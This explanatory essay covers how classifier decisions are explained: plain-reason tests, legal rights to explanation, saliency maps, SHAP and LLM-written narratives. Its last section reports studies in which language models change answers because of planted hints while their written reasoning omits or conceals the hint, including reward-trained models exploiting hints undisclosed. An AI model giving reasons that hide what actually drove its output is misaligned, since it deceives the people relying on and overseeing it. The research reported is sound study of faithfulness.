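# Explaining classifier decisions through named properties, and what it costs in accuracy

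## What counts as a plain-language reason for a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might identify the species of a bird in a photograph or predict whether a loan applicant will repay or default. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, whose calculations no person can follow, so researchers in explainable AI look for ways to give reasons for their outputs. Some build property-based systems, which use properties to make a decision and report those properties as the reason. A property is a feature of an input that a person can name and check, such as a closed loop in a digit or a striped chest on a bird.

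Much of this work uses handwritten digits. Suppose someone writes a four with an open top, and the two upper strokes almost touch. If they did touch, the shape would be a nine. A classifier outputs "four", and a bank clerk who has to enter the amount wants to know why. The explanation could take several forms.

| Form | What the clerk receives |
|---|---|
| Bare label | "Four." |
| Heat map | The digit with colours laid over it, brightest near the top |
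| List of scores | Row 6, column 13: +0.31. Row 6, column 14: +0.28. Row 19, column 15: −0.04. And so on, for all 784 pixels |
| Sentence naming a property | "This is a four and not a nine because the two strokes at the top do not meet. It has no closed loop, and a nine has one." |

With only the label, the clerk can only accept or reject it. The heat map and the scores mark a place in the image but don't show what about that place mattered. The clerk can check whether the sentence is true by looking at the digit.

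### Where the opacity comes from

Developers train a modern classifier on examples instead of writing a rule for recognising fours. They collect examples with the right answers, called training data, and run an algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit those answers. They then count its errors on test data, which are examples kept out of training, because a classifier that had only memorised its training examples would otherwise look excellent.

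Training a neural network adjusts its weights, which are numbers. The network multiplies the brightness of each pixel by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function and feeds the results into another layer, which does the same. A deep network has many such layers. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score.

A model is opaque if its computation contains no reason that a person can follow, even though anyone with the file could redo each step of the arithmetic by hand. Such a model may have millions of weights, and no one chose any of them to stand for "loop" or "crossbar". Training rewards right answers but doesn't force the intermediate numbers to match features that people have words for.

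There are two ways to get a reason. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the decision and leaves the model unchanged. Heat maps and lists of scores are usually post hoc. They are forms of feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its influence on the output. A heat map that shows these scores over the pixels of an image is called a saliency map. In explanation by design, developers build the model so that it has to work out the properties and decide from them, and the reason is read from the decision itself. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) writes a model as *f* and the explanation a user receives as *E(f)*. For a model that is interpretable by design, *E(f)* = *f*. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about the model even when the model classifies correctly.

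### Four tests

Subhash and colleagues surveyed the mathematical definitions used to judge explanations and found that what one paper calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity. It helps to start from what the person asking wants. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) consider a bank customer who asks why she cannot have a loan and is told that the algorithm returned a "no". They argue that this is a reason of a kind, but that it explains as little as "because I said so" does to a child who wants more candy. On their account, a reason becomes a practical explanation when it bears on the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true.

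From here on, a "plain reason" means an explanation in ordinary words that is checkable, specific, contrastive and faithful. The sentence about the open top can pass all four tests, and small changes to it show what each test requires.

A reason is checkable if a layperson can look for the named property in the input. "This is a four and not a nine because unit 212 stands at 0.83, and for a nine it would stay below 0.4" is not checkable, because a layperson cannot find unit 212 in the written digit. This is so even though the reason gives a value, explains why the digit is not a nine, and may describe the network's arithmetic exactly.

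A reason is specific only if it gives the property's value as well as its name. "This is a four and not a nine because of the loop" directs the clerk to the right feature without stating whether the digit has a loop. Working systems also leave out values. *Explainable AI Architectures*, a set of slides from Case Western Reserve University, presents a property-based system that decides by weighted votes. For one digit, the votes split between four, nine and zero, and the system chose four with 87% confidence, "due to the stroke, endpoint, convex hull, and corner properties". (An endpoint is where a stroke stops, and the convex hull is the outline a rubber band would make around the digit.) A reader learns which properties affected the decision, but not how many endpoints the digit has or where its corners are.

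"This is a four because a long stroke runs down its right side" is a definite reason and easy to check, and the classifier may have used that stroke, for instance to rule out a zero. But a nine has the same stroke, so the reason is not contrastive, meaning it doesn't explain why this class won and the runner-up lost. Besold and Uckelman use a red car to show that what counts as an explanation depends on what the asker wants to know. Asked why the car is red, a physics teacher might talk about wavelengths of light, but in a workshop with an order to turn red cars blue, the useful answer is that no one has painted this one yet. For a classifier, the runner-up is a convenient stand-in for the class the asker expected, but a clerk who had read the digit as a seven gets little from a comparison with nine. The Case Western system gives some of the information needed for a contrastive explanation.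 It lists nine as an alternative at about 10% confidence because of the "line" property, and zero at 3% because of several others, but readers have to make the comparison themselves.

An explanation passes the remaining test, faithfulness, if it names what determined the model's output. If most of the fours in the training data came from one batch of forms, and the scanner left a faint grey edge on that batch, the classifier might come to rely on the edge. The sentence about the open top would still be true of the digit, specific and contrastive, but it would be a false account of the classifier, and the clerk could not tell this from the digit or the sentence.

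Faithfulness is the hardest of the four criteria to establish because it requires access to the model. Anyone with the digit and the sentence can apply the other three. An engineer could darken a few pixels to close the gap at the top and run the classifier again. If the output is still "four", the gap looks less like the deciding property, although one trial doesn't settle it, since other properties may have been enough by themselves. Subhash and colleagues illustrate why faithfulness matters in practice with a loan applicant who receives a list of things to change. If she changes them, the decision ought to change.

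A faithful reason may leave out minor influences on the decision, but it must not credit a property that played no part. Some slack is unavoidable, because no sentence can list a million multiplications, and Besold and Uckelman hold that a practical explanation need not be true so long as it approximates the truth. Subhash and colleagues also note a tension between capturing the model's decision process and keeping the explanation easy to understand. Besold and Uckelman would probably still rule out crediting a property that played no part, since they observe that people are good at inventing rationalisations for their own decisions and that we don't generally accept these as adequate explanations.

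A plain-language reason can still be a bad one. "We refused you because you have lived at your address for eight months, and we require two years" passes every test, but the two-year rule may be foolish. Because the reason is plain, the applicant knows what to dispute.

### What the law demands

The EU's general data protection law already sets a standard close to the faithful and contrastive tests. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The referring Austrian court saw clear signs that the little information she later received was wrong, since it gave her a particularly high rating while the actual profile treated her as unable to pay even that sum. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, states that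 the company must describe the procedure "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Disclosing an algorithm is not enough, though it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in *Article 86* by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only for listed high-risk systems and only where other EU law does not already provide the right. This right has little effect yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment published that July postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. For consumer credit, SmarterArticles'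 blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports a separate right to an explanation under an EU directive that applies from 20 November 2026. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have long entitled refused applicants to the specific principal reasons, and a lender cannot merely say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score.

### Counting right and wrong answers

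A reason concerns one decision, but to find out how often a classifier is right, developers count its outputs over the whole test set. Their choice of measure can completely change the verdict. For example, the Case Western slides also cover hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip design, and their data have about one trojan entry for every 250 harmless ones. The counts below are invented but keep that ratio, with 10 trojans among 2,510 entries. "Positive" means that the classifier flags an entry as a trojan. One column is for a somewhat useful detector, and the other is for a rule that always answers "harmless".

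| | How to compute it | Detector | Always "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | trojans it flags | 8 | 0 |
| False negatives (FN) | trojans it misses | 2 | 10 |
| False positives (FP) | harmless entries it flags | 12 | 0 |
| True negatives (TN) | harmless entries it passes | 2,488 | 2,500 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all entries | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 40% | undefined |
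| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 99.5% | 100% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 53% | 0% |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and the useless rule scores best on it. The rule has never found a trojan, but trojans are so rare that missing all of them lowers its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Recall is the share of real trojans that the classifier catches, which for the useless rule is zero. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. The detector's precision is 40%, so an engineer who follows up its alarms will waste more than half the effort, which may be acceptable for catching eight trojans out of ten. Specificity is the share of harmless entries that the classifier leaves alone. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is high only when both are.

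With ten digits instead of two classes, the same counts can be made for each digit in turn, treating that digit as positive and the other nine as negative. Accuracy is a fair summary for MNIST, the standard collection of 70,000 digit images that the slides use, because it has roughly equal numbers of each digit, so a rule that always answered "four" would be right only about one time in ten. The per-digit figures also help the clerk. Along with its answer, the Case Western system reports that 1.9% of its "four" verdicts are wrong, a precision of 98.1%, and that the most common error is mistaking a nine for a four.

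Researchers compare the two kinds of classifier by the accuracy gap, which is the opaque model's accuracy minus the property-based model's on the same task, in percentage points. If the opaque model gets 99% of the digits right and the property-based system 97%, the gap is 2 points. Neither figure measures whether the reasons are faithful. The classifier that relies on the grey edge, for example, will score very well if the test images came through the same scanner as the training images.

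## Why do saliency maps and feature scores fall short of a plain reason?

If a classifier relies on the grey edge left by a scanner, its accuracy won't reveal this, but a heat map might show a bright line down the margin of every digit. Heat maps and lists of scores are produced by feature attribution, the most widely used family of methods in explainable AI. The best-known of these methods are gradient saliency, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. How each method computes its scores determines what a person can learn from them.

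### How the methods compute their scores

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a simple case. If a classifier's score for "four" were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. The score of a deep network, S₄, is far more complicated, but for images I very close to the given image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

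S₄(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S₄/∂I at I₀

The weights w form the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. Back-propagation, a procedure that developers also use in training, computes the whole gradient in one pass. The saliency map shows the size of each weight without its sign:

M(i, j) = |w(i, j)|

A pixel is bright on this map if a slight change to it would change the score a lot.

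Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to a late layer of the network. Their method applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids A₁, A₂ and so on, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the Z positions of a grid, which gives the grid a weight:

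αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S₄/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the grids with these weights and sets negative totals to zero, since they probably belong to other classes:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The result is a small heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they describe, which software stretches over the image.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the method has four steps for an image x:

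1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Grey out a random selection of patches, run the classifier on the altered image z, and record the probability f(z) that it gives to the class. Repeat this many times.
3. Give each altered image a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
4. Fit a weighted sum g of at most K patches to the recorded probabilities, by minimising Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]², where z′ lists the patches that stayed visible.

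The scores are the coefficients of g, and the choice of patches limits what they can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of patches can't explain that label, because no individual patch is responsible for the tone.

SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the model's output as the payout. Suppose a lender's model uses income and time at the current address, and gives one applicant a score of 0.9. The average score over all applicants is 0.2. If the lender keeps her income but fills in other applicants' time at their address, the average is 0.4. If the lender keeps her time at her address but fills in other applicants' incomes,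 the average is 0.3. Each feature's contribution depends on which feature is added first, so the Shapley value averages that contribution over both orders.

| Order | Income adds | Address adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Address first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.7, which is exactly the distance from the average score of 0.2 to her score of 0.9. For n features, with v(S) as the average output when only the features in the set S keep the applicant's values, the general formula is:

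φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. Lundberg and Lee showed that the resulting scores are the only additive ones that meet three conditions. The scores sum to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so in practice software estimates the values. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, Kernel SHAP, uses a weighted regression much like LIME's.

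These calculations combine one person's income with another person's address history, as though the two were unrelated. If people who have lived at one address for decades also tend to earn more, some combinations match almost no real applicants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP still assumes this independence by default.

Averaging also loses information. A second model could give the same 0.2 and 0.9, but 0.6 with her income alone and 0.5 with her address history alone. Its Shapley values would again be 0.4 and 0.3, so the applicant would receive the same list of scores. Suppose the lender approves scores above 0.5 and she moves house, so that her address history no longer stands out. On average, the first model's score drops to 0.4 and she loses the loan, while the second model's score drops only to 0.6 and she keeps it.

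### A location without a property

The central objection to heat maps is that they highlight the pixels a prediction used but don't explain how the model used them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of models that people can follow directly, makes this point.

The open-topped four is a good test because only a few pixels distinguish it from a nine. Adding ink to the gap lowers the score for four and raises the score for nine. Suppose the gradient at one pixel in the gap is −0.8 for four and +0.8 for nine. Gradient saliency drops the sign, so the pixel has a brightness of 0.8 on both maps. A clerk who asks why the digit is a four and not a nine would get the same bright patch as the explanation for either answer.

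Keeping the sign helps somewhat. If the map used one colour for pixels where ink would raise the score and another for pixels where ink would lower it, the clerk could see that ink in the gap counts against a four. But she would still have to work out that the relevant property is an open loop, not the angle of the strokes or how they end.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives a more extreme case, in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photograph of a dog look essentially alike. Some methods do better. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's map for the cat covers only the cat. Grad-CAM is less helpful when the classes share an object. They concede that it easily finds the cat but leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. To address this, they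 multiplied the map by the output of a sharper method, Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards the negative ones along the way. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the animal's stripes.

Work from 2025 confirms the objection and tries to fix part of it. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* points out that a map highlighting fur may be a good answer to "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" but useless for "why a dog and not a cat?", and that viewers may misread which question it answers. *CASE* describes the overlap between classes as a fundamental limitation of gradient-based attribution and proposes a method that isolates the features that distinguish one class. *Finer-CAM* also highlights details that separate the chosen class from similar ones.

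For the four, taking the gradient of S₄ − S₉ instead of S₄ gives the pixel in the gap a value of −0.8 − 0.8 = −1.6, so it stands out more. The long stroke on the right fades because it supports both digits about equally. This map meets the contrastive test for location, but it still isn't specific because it doesn't name a property.

### Maps that ignore the model

A more basic worry is that a map may not reflect the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

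One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the saliency map at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. The other test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of them. Such a network has only memorised its training data and does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the true labels. The experiments covered Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and smaller networks for MNIST digits and pictures of clothing.

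Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. This undermines the use of Guided Grad-CAM to explain the tiger cat classification. The stripes in its map are on the cat, but the fine detail would appear even if the network had learned nothing about stripes. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no model, and found them strikingly similar.

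Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the actual one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Randomisation scrambled the signs of its scores, and the correlation with the original signed map fell to about zero almost immediately. But the multiplication kept the bird in the photograph visible in the map. In MNIST, for example, the background is zero, so multiplying by the image blanks out everything except the digit, leaving a recognisable digit whatever the gradients are.

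In defence of attribution, some methods pass these tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tried that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered one of the multiplying methods so that the outline of a handwritten three no longer appeared in the map of a network trained on shuffled labels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a newer kind of image classifier, designed so that its heat maps come directly from its own computation, and the maps changed a great deal.

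A saliency map that changes whenever the model changes meets a minimum requirement for faithfulness, but it can still misrepresent the model. Meeting this requirement also doesn't count towards the other three tests for a plain reason.

### Scores that do not support conclusions

People take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would help, and a score of zero to mean that changing the feature would make no difference. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that neither conclusion follows in general for SHAP, Integrated Gradients or any other method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the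 score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem assumes, first, that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline contains values further away. Second, it assumes that the family of possible models includes any local behaviour the user wants to ask about, joined to straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

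Suppose now that a user looks only at the scores and tries to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income near this applicant" and "it falls". Any rule for deciding has a specificity and a sensitivity, which is another name for recall. By the theorem,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

when both are measured on the models for which the rule does worst. Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would achieve equality.

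The proof is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness fixes the score as f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Suppose a model rises near the applicant and gives her 0.6. Far away from her, we can attach a straight line and tilt it until the average output over the baseline is also 0.6, which makes the score zero. The same construction gives a score of zero to a model that falls near her. By changing the tilt, we can give either model any other score, so the score doesn't show whether the model rises or falls near her. With several features, we can build the model as a sum of one-feature functions, and linearity lets us apply the same construction to each.

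Real networks might behave better than a worst-case theorem suggests, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including credit approvals) and three of images (including MNIST). For 20 test examples per dataset, they used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They checked these predictions by varying the feature and running the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The researchers treated each pixel in the images as a feature, which is a harsh way to judge maps that people read by region.

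Bilodeau and colleagues cite a practical example of this mistake, an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. They also describe exceptions to their result. Standard methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes to the input. For larger changes, one can run the model many times on altered inputs, as the engineer did by closing the gap in the four. With ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs detect a real dependence more than 90% of the time without false alarms.

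*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that rankings of features also fall short when two features are strongly correlated. Equally good models may rely on either feature, so a ranking of the two can't be both faithful to each model and the same across models. An applicant whose lender retrains its model could therefore receive a different "main reason" even though nothing about her or the quality of the model has changed. Leaving the pair unranked avoids this problem. The core argument is four lines long and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean.

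### What people can do with the maps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether even an imperfect map can help someone judge a decision, in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. The main task was to identify bird species, which few participants could do unaided. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to use the explanations.

In one type of study, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that it was correct. With Grad-CAM maps, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. In another type, they saw four possible classes, each with its own map, and tried to choose the right one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On everyday photographs, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. The maps therefore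 failed when people most needed to overrule the classifier. Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations for a low-risk use only if it were 6.2% more accurate, and for a high-risk use only if it were 10.9% more accurate.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of HIVE because people differ widely when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. The criticism mainly concerns another type of explanation in the studies, which compares parts of an image with stored examples. It applies less to the four-way choice, where each answer is either right or wrong.

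Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps teach people how a classifier behaves. Their 1,150 participants studied images together with the classifier's answers, and some also saw heat maps. They then predicted its answers on new images without any maps. Each person did only one version of the task, so no one could improve through practice with another. The table gives the share of correct predictions after the third and last round of training.

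| Task | No map | Gradient saliency | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (classifier relies on the background) | 62.9% | 73.3% | 84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Kit fox or red fox (half the answers wrong) | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM gave a clear benefit on the huskies and wolves and gradient saliency on the leaves, but none of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues found that this wasn't because the fox maps were less faithful or more complicated than the others. They also measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the regions were more alike. People can learn that a classifier relies on the background from the location of the highlighted region alone. But both kinds of fox have ears, and people can't tell from a bright patch on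 the ears whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or colour. This is the best experimental support for the central objection, although the link with similarity is a correlation across three tasks.

The same study found that maps with better scores on a standard automatic measure of faithfulness were no more useful to people, and possibly less useful. So an explanation can pass one of the four tests but still be of little use because it fails the others.

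Two newer user studies measured people's opinions of the maps instead. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people which heat map gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate whether maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. These opinions can't overturn the earlier findings, because people in the HIVE studies also found explanations of wrong answers convincing.

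### Finding faults in a model

The strongest case for attribution is debugging, where a developer is looking for a flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so some may have improved just by looking again, but Colin and colleagues found a similar benefit with separate groups.

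Attribution works even better on text, because words already have meanings. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on a new set of websites. A version trained without many of these accidental cues reached 69.0% on the websites, although it had scored lower on the original test data. Online workers who compared the two classifiers' explanations usually picked the better classifier.

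For debugging, an explanation has to be faithful enough to expose the flaw and checkable enough for the developer to recognise it. The list of words meets both requirements, and so does the snow map if the viewer can supply the word "snow". The explanation doesn't need to be specific or contrastive, because the developer wants to know whether the classifier uses the background at all. A clerk or loan applicant judging a single decision needs more from an explanation.

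### Putting names on the evidence

Another reply accepts that pixels are the wrong unit and attributes decisions to concepts, which is the literature's word for properties. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, dates from 2018. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the numbers in one of its layers. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction v in which it finds more "stripedness" is the concept activation vector. For each zebra photograph, the researcher computes how the score changes as the layer's numbers h move in that direction:

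sensitivity = ∇S(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this is positive.

A TCAV result is checkable, since anyone can look for stripes. But it isn't specific to a decision, because it describes a whole class and doesn't state whether the animal in a given photograph has stripes. It also isn't contrastive, because stripes might raise the score for "tiger" just as much. Its faithfulness depends on the example pictures. If most of the striped things in them are fabrics, the direction may partly represent cloth.

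CRAFT, from 2023, finds the concepts without a list from the researcher. It cuts images of a class into small pieces, records the network's internal numbers for each piece and breaks the table of numbers into a few recurring patterns. It then varies the strength of each pattern to estimate how much the output depends on it. For each important pattern, the user sees typical image pieces and a heat map of where the pattern occurs in the image being explained. This connects the evidence to a single decision and estimates its influence on the output, which partly meets the faithfulness test. However, the patterns have no names, so the user can check an explanation only by working out what the pieces have in common.

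Researchers have begun to measure whether viewers can recognise the concepts highlighted in an image. *ConEx* (2026), another method that attributes decisions to concepts, includes user studies with 58 participants. They saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates of the same class. They also reported which candidates they could recognise and described those in one or two words. *LLEXICORP* (2025) supplies names for the concepts along with heat maps. In its evaluation, only 61% of responses agreed that the highlighted areas were right, and participants were often unsure whether the named concept was present. Among responses that accepted both the visual pattern and the highlighted areas, 89% rated the explanation useful. Agreement dropped considerably for the less important concepts.

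## Can a language model write the reason afterwards?

People have to put what a heat map shows into words themselves. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are good at putting things into words, so a developer could keep the most accurate opaque classifier and have a language model explain its decisions. There are three ways to do this. The language model can turn feature scores into prose. A model that accepts images can classify the image itself and generate a reason for its decision. A specially trained model can translate a network's internal numbers into text. In all three cases the explanation will read well, but it may not accurately describe how the decision was made.

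### Turning scores into prose

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual procedure. After a classifier makes a prediction, software computes each feature's SHAP value, ranks the features by the size of these values, and puts the top few into a prompt with some further information. A language model then writes the explanation from this prompt. Earlier programs only restated the values in sentences. The newer "narratives" are stories in which features of the input cause the decision.

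Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, found that over 90% of the general audience they surveyed considered narratives written from SHAP values convincing, and 83% of the data scientists said they would probably use them to communicate with such an audience. *How good is my story?* (2024) cites a pilot study whose participants preferred narratives to SHAP plots on a range of measures.

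*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the text itself, using one program to write narratives and another to grade them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The narratives received high grades on all four, especially when the writing program had a few good examples to follow, though grading remained difficult in complex domains. "Accuracy" here means that the narrative agrees with the scores it describes, so an accurate narrative can still mislead the reader about the classifier.

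Consider again the loan applicant who received the same Shapley values from two different models, with income ahead of address history. If she moved house, model A would refuse her and model B would still approve her. Suppose that the narrative reads: "Your income was the main reason for the approval, and you would have qualified even if you had moved recently." This is true of B and false of A. But the language model receives the same prompt in both cases, so it is equally likely to write the sentence:

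P(text | model A) = P(text | model B)

Information theory has a general version of this point, the data processing inequality. If M is the classifier, S is everything in the prompt that came from running it, and T is the text, then

I(M; T) ≤ I(M; S)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The prompt may also contain background facts, for instance that lenders value stability. Such facts make the story more plausible, but they are facts about lending and not about this model.

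More information has to come from running the classifier again. Martens and colleagues also wrote narratives from counterfactual explanations, which give a change to the input that would have changed the decision. A counterfactual could show that model A would have refused the applicant the loan if she had moved recently, and the narrative could then correctly tell her so. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes TalkToModel, a system that lets users ask further questions about an explanation. These questions also add information about the classifier if each one triggers a new calculation on it.

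For data in tables, a narrative can pass two of the four tests for a plain reason. It is checkable if it states a value the applicant knows, such as her income, and contrastive if it starts from a counterfactual. It is at most as faithful as the scores it describes, and the story form tends to make it less so. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values don't in general show whether raising a feature would raise the output, but readers may infer this from a story about causes and effects.

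Images are a harder case because the features are pixels. If a language model is told that the output is "four" and that the highest scores lie near the top of the digit, it may well write that the two upper strokes do not meet, because its training text describes how a four differs from a nine. That would be true of the digit, but the scores could look the same if the classifier had responded to the angle of the strokes.

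### Asking the classifier itself

A vision-language model converts an image into the same kind of internal numbers that it uses for words, then writes text piece by piece. It can name the digit and give a reason in one reply. If the answer comes first, the written reason can't have influenced it. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can influence the answer, but so can everything else in the image and the prompt, including things the reasoning leaves out.

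Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint. They could show a model 100 fours, then show them again with a note in the prompt that the customer meant to write a nine. Suppose that 40 answers switch to "nine" and that 10 of the accompanying reasons mention the note. The measure is

acknowledgement rate = reasons that mention the hint / answers that the hint changed

which is 25% in this invented example. The other 30 reasons presumably describe closed loops, and they are unfaithful because the note changed the answer. An early study of this kind was *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and three co-authors. Such studies have shown, as *Beyond What They Say* (2026) summarises them, that a hint can shift a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

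Later work tried to train models to mention the influence in their explanations. *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, by Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, used hints such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", where A is wrong. The model's explanations acknowledged the hints' influence 8% of the time at first, and 42% after training on examples that acknowledged it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They rewarded the wrong answers that a new set of hints pointed to, which encouraged the model to exploit the hints.

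| Training before the rewards | Acknowledgement rate afterwards | Responses that exploited a hint without revealing it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that admit the influence | 94% | 6% |
| None | 10% | 88% |
| Training to resist hints | 1% | 99% |

The model in the top row gave better reasons but still followed bad hints. Even so, a person who reads that a professor's opinion decided the model's answer knows what to dispute. The experiment used hints in text, so it doesn't show that the same training would work for a cue in an image.

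*Beyond What They Say* cites an earlier study in which vision-language models mentioned subtle biases in images less often than explicit biases in text. That study also distinguished between reasons that admit relying on a cue, reasons that mention the cue but reject it, and reasons that omit it. A rejection can mislead more than an omission, because the reader sees that the model detected the cue and assumes that the cue didn't affect the decision.

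*Beyond What They Say* planted cues in the image, the text or both, sometimes pairing a cue to the right answer with a cue to a wrong one. It counted the errors that matched a misleading cue and separately recorded whether the model acknowledged each cue. The image and text cues differed in how noticeable they were and how much they revealed, so the comparison applies only to these designs, not to images and text in general. Still, the grey edge left by a scanner is a subtle image cue, and a clerk who relied on the model's account would probably not learn of it.

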